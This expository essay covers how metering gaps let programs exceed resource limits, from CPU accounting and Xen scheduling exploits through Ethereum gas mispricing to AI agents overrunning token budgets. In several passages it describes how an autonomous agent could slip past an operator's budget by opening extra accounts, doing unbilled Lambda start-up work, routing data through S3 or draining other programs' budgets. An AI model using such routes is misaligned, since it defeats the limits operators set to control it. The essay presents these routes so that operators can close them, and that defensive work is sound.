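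Sampling errors in CPU accounting cancel out only if the program's timing is independent of the clock's. *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) describes a program that was always asleep when the clock ticked. On Linux, it competed with an honest program that used all the processor time it could get. The first program took 80% of the processor, but the system's monitoring tool showed it using 0%. The honest program got 20% and the tool showed 99.3%, so an administrator who used the tool to find and stop the heavy user would have stopped the honest program.

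The false reading also gave the hidden program priority. Schedulers, which decide what runs next, favour programs that have used little processor time, so a program that seemed to use none went to the front of the queue. It kept its 80% share however many ordinary programs competed with it. Of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler that the researchers examined, only Mac OS X was immune, as a side effect of a design without regular ticks.

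Measuring processor time exactly did not always stop a program from taking over the processor. Solaris kept an exact record, but its scheduler used sampled figures. When the researchers added exact accounting to Linux 2.6, their program still took over, because that scheduler also favoured programs that slept often, on the assumption that a person was using them. They then wrote a patch that stopped it with negligible overhead.

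Tsafrir and colleagues had first seen the effect by chance. While a film was playing, the program that drew it on the screen started just after each tick and finished before the next, so Linux charged it for only 2% of the time it used. A sampled meter could miss an agent's work in the same way without anyone intending it.

The same flaw reached the cloud through Xen, a hypervisor (a program that divides a physical machine among virtual machines). Amazon used a modified version of Xen for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing* (Zhou, Goel and colleagues, 2011) compared exploiting the flaw to hiding whenever a train conductor checks tickets. In the paper's laboratory tests, a virtual machine entitled to a third of a processor core obtained up to 98% of the core.

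EC2 customers paid by the hour for a virtual machine of a given size, whatever they did with it. A "Small" machine cost $0.085 an hour in late 2010, and Amazon capped it at about 40% of a core. Zhou and colleagues used up to 85% of a core, so they got about twice the service for the same price. Amazon's version of Xen protected the other customers on the same physical machine, who lost almost nothing. The extra processor time came from capacity that would otherwise have been idle, and Amazon bore the loss.

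To repair the meter, they worked out a general condition that sleeping for a time t must never reduce a program's recorded use by more than t. Xen's fixed checks broke this condition, because a machine that slept for one millisecond around a check avoided a charge for ten. If Xen instead checks at a random moment in each ten-millisecond interval, a machine that runs for nine of those milliseconds has a 90% chance of being charged for ten. Its average charge is therefore nine milliseconds, which is what it used.

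Zhou and colleagues tested exact timing and three forms of random checking. All four held the cheating machine to about 33% of a core, its fair share, and slowed ordinary programs by less than 1%. One of the random forms still had a theoretical weakness. It made exactly one check per interval, so a program that could detect the check could then cheat undetected until the next interval. Amazon gave the researchers separate machines for their tests, had them try a corrected version and then installed a fix across EC2.

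### Moving data by the cheaper route

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into zones and charges for data that passes between EC2 machines in different zones, once when it leaves and again when it arrives. AWS's *Amazon VPC* price page lists the rate between linked private networks as $0.01 a gigabyte in each direction. The newsletter Last Week in AWS checked this with a test transfer and found that AWS billed each gigabyte twice, for a total of two cents.

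Amazon doesn't charge for moving data between an EC2 machine and S3, its storage service, within a region, whatever zone the machine is in. *Slashing Data Transfer Costs in AWS by 99%* (Willison, 2024) describes how Daniel Kleinstein saw that this gives customers another way to move data between zones. One machine saves the data to S3, a machine in another zone reads it, and the customer deletes the copy and pays only for the storage service.

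The saving calculated below is for one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in 10,000 files of 100 megabytes each, if S3 holds each file for an hour. The request and storage rates come from a worked example in AWS's *Amazon S3* price list. That example is for a version of S3 that stores tables, but Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists the same request prices for ordinary S3 storage in the eastern United States.

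| Charge for moving one terabyte | Directly | Through S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, at $0.02 per gigabyte | $20.00 | none |
| 10,000 writes, at $0.005 per 1,000 | none | $0.050 |
| 10,000 reads, at $0.0004 per 1,000 | none | $0.004 |
| One hour's storage, at $0.0265 per gigabyte per month | none | $0.037 |
| Total | $20.00 | $0.091 |

The route through S3 costs about 220 times less than the direct transfer. But S3 charges for each request however little data it carries, so for files smaller than about 270 kilobytes, the requests alone cost more than transferring the files directly. If the customer forgets to delete the copy, storage charges use up the saving in about 23 days. If the data reaches S3 through a NAT gateway, which connects private machines to outside services, AWS also charges $0.045 a gigabyte for processing it, or $45 for the terabyte.

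All of this is a legal way to save money. The customer hides nothing and pays the published price for every service used. AWS gives similar advice on its pricing page, where it explains how to avoid the NAT gateway charge by sending data to S3 through a free connection instead.

A budget that capped only transfer fees would not limit data moved through S3, because that route incurs none. A $20 cap on total spending would limit cost, but an agent could still move one terabyte directly or about 220 terabytes through S3. An operator who wants to limit how much data an agent moves, perhaps because the data is sensitive, has to count bytes on both routes.

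A provider can close a gap like this by matching the two prices. AWS (2022) partly did this when it dropped the charge for traffic between zones on two networking services, PrivateLink and Transit Gateway, while keeping PrivateLink's separate charge for processing data. It still charges for direct traffic between EC2 machines in different zones, so sending data through S3 still saves money.

### Start-up time that AWS did not bill

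Lambda is an AWS service that runs short programs, called functions, on request. Customers pay for the time a function runs, multiplied by the memory allocated to it. If no copy of the function is ready, Lambda first prepares one by fetching the code and running any set-up steps the customer has written. This start-up phase can last up to ten seconds. Until August 2025, AWS did not charge for this phase when customers uploaded a function as a ZIP file and ran it in one of AWS's standard language environments, though it did charge in other cases, such as functions packaged as container images.

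AWS illustrated the change with a function that took 101 milliseconds to start and then ran for 250. Under the old rule the customer paid for 251 milliseconds, and under the new one for 351, an increase of 40%. Most customers' bills would rise by much less, because Lambda keeps copies ready for reuse and start-ups occur in fewer than 1% of calls. If one call in a hundred needed a start-up like this one, the average charge would rise by about 0.4%.

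The set-up steps can include useful work, and AWS recommended using them to download data or calculate tables that later calls would need. If a function calculated for four seconds during start-up and one second afterwards, AWS would have billed its owner for one second. An agent whose budget relied on billed time could have done a lot of computing that the budget didn't count, provided that most of its calls needed a fresh start.

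AWS had already been measuring start-up time and reporting it in customers' logs, much as Solaris kept exact figures that its scheduler did not use. AWS fixed the gap by adding this existing measurement to the bill. It presented the change as making its billing uniform and did not accuse anyone of abuse. Customers who had moved work into the start-up phase had followed both the rules and AWS's advice.

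### Free allowances multiplied by thousands of accounts

Many providers give new customers some free computing. GitHub, which hosts software projects and can also build and test them, offered each free account 2,000 minutes of machine time a month. The limit applied per account, not per person.

In October 2022 the security company Sysdig reported on an operation that automatically opened accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which earns digital coins through large amounts of calculation. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) named the operation PurpleUrchin and counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, all services for building or running software.

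*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a later report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the total far higher. Published in January 2023, it counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the operation opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Even at three a minute, the new accounts added 6,000 minutes to its monthly allowance every minute, at least until GitHub closed them.

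The mining used computing worth far more than it earned. Morin estimated that earning $137 would take several thousand free accounts and computing that would cost about $103,000 at GitHub's cheapest paid rate. Each account used about $15 worth of computing a month, so $103,000 corresponds to nearly 7,000 accounts used for a month, each earning about two cents.

Each account made so little profit that even a little extra work or expense to open one should have made the mining pointless. Providers had already tried to make accounts harder to open. Some required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from programs, and others required a valid credit card. PurpleUrchin solved the puzzles automatically. Unit 42 also found unpaid bills, one of the largest for $190, and concluded that the operators had used fake or stolen cards. Requiring a card then increased the provider's losses, because an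 account with a card on file could run up charges beyond the free allowance.

This was plainly abuse, since it depended on false identities and unpaid debts. An autonomous agent with a browser and an email address could also open accounts, and it might have a stronger reason to do so. The miners could turn an account into only two cents' worth of coins, whereas an agent that needed the computing itself would get $15 worth. A fee that deterred miners might therefore not deter an agent. The operator would have to make the agent's budget cover all the accounts it controls, or stop it from opening any.

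### Slowing a neighbour to gain speed

When customers share a physical machine, one customer's program can also run faster if another's runs less. In *Resource-Freeing Attacks*, Varadarajan, Kooburat and colleagues (2012) studied how a customer might cause this on purpose. They looked most closely at the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Xen divided processor time and main memory among customers, but on the hardware of the day it could not limit how much cache each one used.

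A busy web server slows down a cache-dependent program running on the same machine. It interrupts the program briefly at every request and replaces some of the data in the cache with its own. In the laboratory, a web server receiving 3,000 requests a second made a cache-dependent test program take about three and a half times as long.

The attack added a few computation-heavy requests to the web server's ordinary traffic. These used up the server's processor allowance, so Xen stopped letting it interrupt other programs. They also left the server less time for its ordinary visitors. The test program then kept more of its data in the cache.

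In the laboratory, the test program's performance improved by up to 60% with Xen's default settings, and by up to 212% when the researchers fixed both virtual machines to the same core. The program was an extreme case, designed to depend on the cache. Seven benchmarks that were more typical gained 3.4 percentage points on average. The researchers also ran the attack on nine EC2 machines, using their own accounts for both the attacker and the victim. The test program gained 6% on average there, and 13% at best. On the machine with the best result, two of the other three programs they tried became slower.

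The attacker's gain harmed the victim, whose web server in one laboratory test could answer only 1,995 of the 3,000 ordinary requests it received each second. The server's owner would lose the unanswered traffic and also pay for the extra work. The attacker needed less than 1% of a processor to send the attack requests. Because cloud customers pay by time, making a program run faster also lowers the attacker's bill.

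The attack was possible because no meter counted cache use and the computation the attacker requested was charged to the web server's account. Every processor meter was correct and every processor ceiling held. The attack even depended on the victim's ceiling, because reaching it made the web server interrupt less. An agent that can send requests to other programs can use up their budgets in the same way while using very little of its own.

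Varadarajan and colleagues doubted that a provider could detect the attack, because it needs only a few requests a second and uses functions the website offers everyone. A customer could avoid the attack by renting a whole physical machine, but that costs much more. A provider could also keep each customer's unused share idle instead of lending it to others. EC2 already appeared to do this with processor time, but the attack worked through the cache, and dividing the cache slows down programs that use a lot of memory. The cheapest remedy they discussed was to watch which programs interfere with each other and run them at different times or on different processors. This reduces the interference, and therefore the benefit of attacking, but doesn't guarantee any customer a fixed share.

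### Prices, identities and "unlimited" plans

AWS's current pricing has several rules that make it harder for customers to shift their use to what isn't billed. Some of the cheaper kinds of S3 storage bill every file as at least 128 kilobytes stored for at least 30 days, so a customer can't store millions of tiny files, or keep files for an hour, at the low monthly rate. A newer service for searching stored data counts each result as at least 256 bytes, because even a tiny result costs AWS something to look up. An operator can write the same kind of minimum into an agent's budget, so that every action uses up at least a set amount, however little the meter records.

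AWS also charges for scarce resources that customers hold without using. A public internet address costs $0.005 an hour, or $3.60 for a 30-day month, whether or not it is connected to anything. Open files and process IDs are similarly scarce inside the kernel.

Free allowances are safer when the provider adds up a customer's use across services and regions. AWS gives customers 100 gigabytes of free transfer to the internet each month, counted once across nearly all its services and regions, so spreading traffic over ten regions doesn't increase the allowance. Opening ten accounts still might, and the PurpleUrchin case suggests that CAPTCHAs and card checks can't reliably prevent it. The provider has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same person, which is harder than metering each one. This is easier for an agent's operator, which can issue the agent's accounts itself and so know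 which ones belong together.

A flat price is safe for a provider only if something else limits use, as the 40% cap on EC2's Small machines was meant to do. Some small AWS machines normally slow down after long periods of heavy use, but AWS now has an "Unlimited" mode that keeps them at full speed and charges for the extra processor time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* page lists this time at $0.04 to $0.096 an hour for each virtual processor, depending on the machine and its operating system. At $0.05 an hour, one virtual processor that ran entirely on extra time for 30 days would add $36 to the bill. Because this mode removes a limit on processor time, an operator who switches it on for an agent also needs a hard limit on spending.

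## Ethereum gas: one meter for several resources

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record shared by thousands of computers, on which anyone can run programs. It charges for processor time, storage and data transfer in a single unit called gas, whereas a cloud bill lists each separately. The computers, called nodes, keep the record in step by each repeating the same work, so a program that never finished would stall all of them at once. The network therefore needs a limit that holds even against strangers who could profit by breaking it.

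### A fixed price for every operation

Programs on Ethereum are called smart contracts, and a user runs one by sending a transaction. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) works through a short example. Three instructions that load numbers cost 3 gas each, a multiplication costs 5, and saving the result in a new storage location costs 20,000, for a total of 20,014. Every transaction also has a base charge of 21,000, which brings the total to 41,014. The sender pays this total times the price per unit of gas.

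The sender sets a gas limit for each transaction. Before each operation, the node subtracts the operation's price from the remaining gas. If too little remains, the node stops the program and undoes its changes, but the sender still pays. Because the node charges before it acts, a program can't exceed its limit. A second limit applies to each block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to its record every few seconds. This limit protects the nodes, which have to finish checking one block before the next arrives. The block limit was 10 million gas in early 2020 and, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026), had reached 60 million by November 2026.

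Gas charges have to be fixed in advance because every node must arrive at the same total. If nodes charged for measured time, a program might finish within its limit on a fast computer but not on a slow one, and the two would disagree about the outcome. The charges are therefore estimates of the resources each operation uses on a typical node. If the estimates are too low, a program can stay within its gas limit and still overload the nodes.

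### Two resources under one cap

Suppose a node has time for 100 processor operations and 100 disk operations per block, and can do both at once because they use different parts of the machine. A processor operation uses 1 gas. The table shows what a single cap would allow.

| Price of a disk operation | Cap on total gas | Most disk operations allowed | Room for 100 of each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | No |
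| 1 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | No |

The cap of 100 is safe, but a block with 50 operations of each type reaches it while using only half the node's capacity. A cap of 200 allows blocks that use the full capacity, but it also allows 200 disk operations, twice what the disk can handle. If each disk operation is charged only 0.1 gas, even the cap of 100 allows 1,000 of them, ten times too many. Two separate caps of 100, one for each type of operation, would allow exactly the blocks that are safe.

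Buterin (2024), in *Multidimensional gas pricing*, puts this generally. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, writes the gas limit as

x₁ × data + x₂ × computation < N,

where x₁ and x₂ are the prices, whereas the real safety limit is often closer to

max(x₁ × data, x₂ × computation) < N.

When n resources each have their own limit, a single cap may reduce what the network can do by up to a factor of n.

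The mismatch is worst for a resource that most transactions use lightly. According to *Multidimensional EIP 1559*, a forum proposal from 2022, data made up about 3% of the gas in an average block. A full block containing only data would hold about 67 times as much data as an average block, because data's share of the gas would rise about 33-fold and average blocks were only half full. Developers had to price data for that worst case even though it almost never occurred, so ordinary users paid more.

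A single cap also changes how much work an agent can do when it has several routes to the same result. Let G be the gas cap, pᵢ the gas charged per unit of resource i, and aᵢ the amount of that resource that route i needs for one unit of work. Route i then uses pᵢ × aᵢ gas per unit of work, and an agent that takes the route using the least gas can do at most G divided by the smallest pᵢ × aᵢ. If the charge for one resource is ten times too low, the limit can rise tenfold, even if the other charges are accurate. A charge of zero removes the limit altogether, just as leaving the resource uncounted would.

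### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeated an instruction called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the length of another contract's code. A node may have to fetch that code from disk, but the instruction cost only 20 gas, the price of four multiplications. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that a transaction could require about 50,000 disk fetches and that some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check. Block production fell to between a third and a half of its usual rate but never stopped completely. Perez and Livshits estimate that one cent paid for about 1,500 of these instructions.

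Buterin first asked users to enlarge their nodes' memory caches and vote to cut the block gas limit about threefold. Three weeks later, with attacks continuing, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended lowering the limit to 500,000 gas. A lower limit reduced the damage one block could do, but it also left less room for everyone else's transactions, even though the problem was the gas prices of a few instructions.

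Another attack used SUICIDE, an instruction that cost nothing. It deletes a contract and sends the contract's remaining money to an address the program chooses. If that address is new, the network creates an account that every node must store. The attacker repeatedly created and deleted contracts, adding a new account each time for almost no fee, until nodes ran short of memory. Ethereum metered every instruction, but because SUICIDE's price was zero, the accounts it created were in effect unmetered.

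The fix was EIP-150 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150), which took effect in October 2016. It raised the gas cost of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 and that of SUICIDE from zero to 5,000, with a further charge for creating an account. Using EXTCODESIZE 50,000 times now cost 35 million gas instead of 1 million, more than a block could hold even in 2024. The higher gas costs could not remove accounts that nodes were already storing, so Swende announced a separate upgrade to delete the empty ones.

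Correct prices also go out of date. Ethereum keeps its accounts and stored data in a tree that nodes search step by step. Ethereum Foundation (2021), the non-profit that supports the network's development, explained that finding one account took eight or nine database lookups, and that prices had to rise as the network grew. EIP-150 set the price of reading a stored value at 200 gas. ChainSecurity, a firm that audits smart contracts, describes a later upgrade that raised it to 800. The same upgrade cut the price of sending data from 68 gas a byte to 16. By 2024, reading a stored value could cost 2,100 gas.

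### Breeding the slowest program

The 2016 attackers found their underpriced instructions by hand, but Perez and Livshits automated the search. They first modified a node to time each instruction as it re-ran about two and a half months of real transactions. Multiplication and division both cost 5 gas, but division took about five times as long. Raising a number to a power cost ten times as much gas as division, yet took 40% less time.

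They then compared gas with the resources that whole transactions used. After EIP-150, gas had a correlation of 0.907 with the amount of new storage (1 would be perfect), but only 0.507 with running time. A program that stored nothing new might therefore use little gas and still take a long time to run.

Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the node already had the necessary data in memory. No fixed price can suit both cases, because a price high enough for a slow disk read overcharges a read from memory many times over.

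A genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding, looked for the worst programs. It started with random programs of about 4,000 instructions, favouring instructions that had been slow relative to the gas they used. It then repeatedly ran the programs, recombined them in favour of those that processed the least gas per second, and swapped some instructions at random. An average transaction on the same machine ran at about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million, and generation 243 at only 107,000, nearly 190 times slower than average. A block of these programs stayed within the 10 million gas limit but took 93 seconds to run, while a new block arrived about every 13 seconds.

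The programs also slowed down other versions of the node software, although the search had used only one, Aleth.

| Node software | Seconds to run 10 million gas of the slow programs |
|---|---|
| Aleth | 93.6 |
| Geth | 75.6 |
| Parity | 47.1 |
| Parity, on a more powerful machine | 18.2 |
| Geth, after a fix | 3.3 |

At January 2020 prices, an attacker could have spent about $0.74 a block to stop ordinary computers from keeping up with the blockchain. Perez and Livshits could not tell how many nodes this would affect because nobody knew what hardware most of them used. They reported the problem in October 2019, and Ethereum's developers replied within a day and tested a fix within four days.

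The fix made Geth read stored data faster but did not change gas prices. Raising them might not have been enough, because the slow programs relied mainly on instructions whose prices Ethereum had already raised. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, recommends treating gas prices as measurements and revising them based on what programs actually use. An operator who converts an agent's tokens, processor time and calls into one unit would have to update the conversion rates in the same way.

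### A separate meter for data

By early 2024, much of the data on Ethereum came from rollups, networks that process transactions elsewhere and record the results on Ethereum for security. Rollup users wanted cheaper data. Each byte cost 16 gas and a block could hold 30 million gas, so a block could contain at most about 1.9 megabytes, although the average block contained 0.15. Cutting the price to 4 gas per byte would have raised the maximum to 7.5 megabytes, but Buterin wrote that the network could barely handle 1.9.

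EIP-4844, which took effect in March 2024, gave rollups a separate space for their data. Each block could hold up to six "blobs" of about 125 kilobytes, priced and limited separately from gas. The largest possible block grew only to about 2.6 megabytes, but rollups became about 100 times cheaper and their traffic more than tripled. Under a single meter, making data that cheap would have made the largest possible block far larger.

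The blob price adjusts to demand. Ethereum aimed for an average of three blobs per block and kept a running total, E, of the excess over that target, with a minimum of zero. The price was proportional to e^(E/25.47). A full block of six blobs added three to E, which raised the price by about 12.5%, and twenty full blocks in a row raised it roughly tenfold. The price keeps average use near the target, and the limit of six controls the worst block. Under a single gas limit, developers choose prices that make the worst block safe and have to accept whatever average use results.

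With separate limits, developers can also raise the limit on one resource without raising the others. Ethereum Foundation (2025) scheduled increases that took the blob target from 6 to 14 and the maximum from 9 to 21 by January 2026, without changing the price of any other operation.

A simpler method is to charge each transaction for whichever resource it uses most. EIP-7623, as Buterin described it in 2024, would keep the price of ordinary data at 16 gas a byte but make every transaction pay at least 48 gas for each byte it contained. A transaction that also did a lot of computing would already pay more than that minimum, so its cost would not change. A block could then hold only about 0.6 megabytes of ordinary data. Ethereum has since adopted a minimum of this kind, and the project's official catalogue, Ethereum Improvement Proposals, lists an increase for the next upgrade.

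Charging each transaction only for its largest resource gives users a reason to combine transactions. Suppose one transaction uses 100 gas of data and another uses 100 gas of computation. Separately they cost 200 gas, but a single transaction that did both jobs would cost 100. An agent could reduce its charges in the same way by merging tasks if its budget charged each task only for its largest resource.

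### Letting each price follow demand

Blobs apply a more general idea, which is to price each resource separately. In *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources*, Diamandis, Evans and colleagues (2022) point out that a single unit fixes the relative prices of resources that can't replace one another inside a node. Spare disk capacity, for example, doesn't help a busy processor. In their method, the network's designer first writes a loss function, a formula for how bad each combination of resource use would be. The problem of minimising that loss while serving users as well as possible then splits into two parts, connected by the prices. The network calculates how much of each resource to supply, and users and block producers decide which transactions are worth their cost.

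In the simplest case, the designer wants the use of each resource to match a target. If uᵢ is the amount used in the last block, tᵢ the target and η a small constant that sets the speed of adjustment, each price changes by

η × (uᵢ − tᵢ).

Suppose both targets are 50, the last block used 50 processor operations and 80 disk operations, and η is 0.01. The disk price rises by 0.3 and the processor price stays the same. Nobody has to guess the right ratio between the two in advance. *Multidimensional Blockchain Fees are (Essentially) Optimal* (2024), a later mathematical study of the method, notes that the blockchains Avalanche and Penumbra have also adopted separate prices.

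There is good evidence that fixed ratios don't fit real use for long. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a rollup that runs the same kind of program. Writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas that programs used on Ethereum. On Base, the leading uses were reading from storage (29.2%) and computation (24.3%). Ethereum's mix also shifted toward computation as its block limit doubled during the year.

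A price that follows demand discourages use, but anyone willing to pay can continue. Each resource therefore also needs a limit if a brief surge in its use could do harm.

### The case for a single meter

One meter is much easier to use than several. Buterin grants that it lets a developer tell at once which of two programs is cheaper, whereas with several floating prices the answer may depend on the day. It also makes work easier for block builders, who can rank transactions by fee per unit of gas.

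A single cap can also contain an agent more tightly when the agent can do the same job with either kind of operation. Separate caps of 100 would then allow 200 units of work, while a combined cap of 100 holds the agent to 100. In the node example, the combined cap wasted half the machine because it never allowed 100 operations of each kind. An operator who wants to limit total work may still prefer it, provided that it weights each kind of operation correctly.

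The most serious difficulty with several meters arises when contracts call other contracts. A contract often has to call untrusted code, and it protects itself by passing on only part of its gas. If it has 100,000 left and passes on 60,000, it is guaranteed 40,000 to finish its own work. Existing contracts state the amount passed on as a single number. If Ethereum metered disk operations separately, that number would not limit them, and the untrusted contract could use up the whole disk allowance, leaving its caller unable to save a result.

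Buterin suggests a rule, which he calls "somewhat ugly", that treats the single number as a proportion. If a contract has g₁ of the main kind of gas left and gᵢ of each other kind, and it passes on S of the main kind, the contract it calls also receives (S/g₁) × gᵢ of each other kind. A contract with 100,000 processor gas and 20,000 disk gas that passed on 60,000 processor gas would also pass on 12,000 disk gas, and keep 40,000 and 8,000. Old contracts could keep using one number, but they couldn't choose a different share for each resource.

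Changes to a single meter can disrupt contracts too. EIP-150 also required every contract to keep at least 1/64 of its remaining gas when it called another. Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) argues that this rule made a transaction's gas needs harder to estimate, and that this difficulty held back adoption of the platform.

### Six counts and one limit

*EIP-8011* (Silva, Crapis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that would not require changes to contracts. A node would split the gas for each operation into six counts: computation, access to stored data, transaction size, memory, growth of the state and growth of the historical record. A transaction would still have one limit and pay one fee, both based on the sum. Only the block limit would change, and it would apply to the largest of the six totals.

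Suppose the block limit is 100. One transaction uses 60 gas of computation and 10 of state growth, and another uses 10 of computation and 70 of state growth. Today they can't fit in the same block, because together they use 150. EIP-8011 would apply the limit to each resource separately, so both would fit, with totals of 70 for computation and 80 for state growth. In a sample of 5,000 blocks, state growth was the largest of the six resources, at 30.2% of all gas. With that mix, a block could hold about 3.3 times as much gas in total before state growth reached the limit.

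A participant in the forum discussion of *Going multidimensional*, an earlier version of the idea with four limits, worried that with that extra room, if each limit were as high as the existing one, users could consume four times as much gas and nodes would need much more powerful hardware. In *A practical proposal for Multidimensional Gas Metering*, the proposers replied that they were measuring what every operation used so that they could set gas costs that kept the load within what a standard node could handle.

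The disagreement is about whether a node can use its resources at the same time. If the processor has to wait for the disk, 100 operations of each kind take twice as long as 100 of one kind, so the limit should apply to their sum. EIP-8011 lists computation and access to stored data as two parts of the time needed to run a block. Separate limits for those two could therefore be unsafe unless the node can do both at once or the limits are set lower.

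*Glamsterdam PFI stand*, a list of positions from the team behind the Erigon node software, called EIP-8011 "a massive change" that would not fit into Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam. The proposal is still a draft and is not on the official list for that upgrade.

### What Ethereum is adopting

In Glamsterdam, *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) will instead count state creation on a separate meter and raise its price. All other operations use regular gas, and a block is full when either total reaches the limit.

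State needs its own meter because making nodes faster doesn't reduce how much they have to store. A developer's notes on *EIP-8037* give the example of a network that can process 10 million gas a second and has three seconds for each block, so its limit is 30 million gas, enough to create 3 units of state. If an upgrade allows five seconds, the limit can rise to 50 million gas, enough for 5 units. If nodes then become ten times faster, it can rise to 500 million, enough for 50 units. Nodes could process such a block in time, but they would have to store all the state it created.

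Node software from the project bluealloy charges 1,530 gas per byte of new state and counts a new storage location as 64 bytes, for a total of 97,920 gas. The same operation takes 20,000 gas in Perez and Livshits's example. Elowsson, D'Amato and Silva (2025) estimated in *EIP-8075* that if the charge for state creation rose without an added meter, state creation could take up 64.7% to 78.5% of all gas, leaving much less room in each block for everything else.

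Under EIP-8037 both kinds of gas still share one floating price, so the network can't make state more expensive without doing the same to computation. *Designs for EVM gas accounting in EIP-7999* attributes the shared price to a wish not to delay Glamsterdam and warns that it may cause failures. EIP-8075, a draft, would adjust the cost of state automatically to keep its growth near 250 mebibytes (about 262 megabytes) a day. *EIP-7999* (Elowsson and Buterin, 2025), also a draft, would go further and give every resource its own price, while the sender would set a single maximum in ether, Ethereum's currency. Operators often limit AI agents by a single sum of money too.

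Even the limited change has been hard to introduce. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* reported that, when past transactions were replayed, the new prices affected only a small set of contracts. Glamsterdam went live on one test network in October, but developers postponed it on another, Hoodi, after ChainSecurity found projects that would become vulnerable because they relied on the old gas rules. ChainSecurity and another firm, Dedaub, identified about 200 kinds of contract that the changes could affect.

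According to Chowdhary (2026) in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, none of the problems was critical, and developers decided on November 26 to go ahead without changing the proposals. Hoodi is due to upgrade on December 15, 2026, with a block limit of 200 million gas. Developers have not yet set a date for the main network.

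## AI agents that overran their budgets, and the cloud spending caps of 2026

Ethereum charges for each operation before carrying it out, but most software for running AI agents determines what a step cost only after someone has paid for it. Users have often discovered overruns from their bills.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, collects such cases from the GitHub issue trackers (where users report bugs) of 21 open-source agent projects. Khan searched for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "cost", and kept 110 of 167 candidates: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget feature, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026.

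The largest loss a user reported was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck repeatedly condensing its own history. Khan sorted all 110 entries by what drove the cost up.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step in a loop | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Ever more text sent to the model | 13 | 7 |
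| Ever more use of storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Work handed out to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Model settings that the framework silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Two people labelled the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. If pₒ is the share of entries they labelled alike and pₑ is the share they would have labelled alike by luck, then

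κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

For the four basic labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's acknowledgement and feature request), the raters agreed 89.4% of the time. Chance would have given about 35%, so κ was 0.837, which is strong. For the eight mechanisms, κ was only 0.44. The raters reliably recognised problems with seeing costs (0.78) and with media (0.65), but the other mechanisms overlap, since an agent that repeats a failed step usually also sends more and more text. The counts in the table are therefore rough. The figure of 63 is also less certain than the first κ suggests, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from the other entries in a different step that didn't use the four labels.

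None of this shows how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their users' complaints about costs, and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without trouble. To check that the search terms had not produced the pattern, Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without regard to complaints and found possible cases in 12. This counts projects with at least one report, so it doesn't measure how often runs go over budget, and only one person labelled the sample. The catalogue has 25 entries from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but the number of people using agents also grew.

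Khan also notes that every overrun in the catalogue was discovered after somebody had paid for it. That is expected in a collection of bug reports, because users don't report overruns that a limit prevented. It is more informative that maintainers fixed several of the bugs within a day or two of the report, because this means the fixes were often easy.

### Checking the cap after paying

Suppose an agent has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.95. Before the next call to a model, its software checks that spending is below the cap and allows the call. The cost of the call, $0.20, is known only when the reply arrives. The software then records a total of $1.15 and refuses all further calls. The agent exceeded its cap because the check, though it worked as designed, counted only past spending and left out the cost of the next call.

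The remedy is reservation, which means setting aside the maximum possible cost of an action before it starts. Before each model call, the software measures the text it will send, sets a limit on the length of the reply, and uses the provider's prices to calculate the most the call could cost. If that is more than the remaining budget, it doesn't make the call. Otherwise it deducts the maximum from the budget, makes the call, and returns whatever wasn't spent.

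Khan compared a program that reserves money this way with five existing tools, using a task where the agent kept retrying and a cap of two cents. All five tools went over the cap in each of their 30 runs, and the reserving program never did. Three of the five count rounds of work rather than money. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, tools of that kind let spending reach about 14 times the cap on the most verbose model, because limiting the number of rounds doesn't limit the length of each one.

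Reservation makes part of the budget temporarily unusable. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the number of bytes and adds a safety margin. On average, it reserved 6.2 times a call's actual cost, so it could refuse a $0.10 call when an agent had $0.50 left. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reserve close to the actual cost, but it added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

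### Reasoning tokens beyond the output limit

A calculated maximum cost can be too low if the provider can bill for more output than the limit allows. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider charges for these as output even though the user often doesn't see them. According to Khan, the output limit that the software sends with a call doesn't cap the tokens used for these steps.

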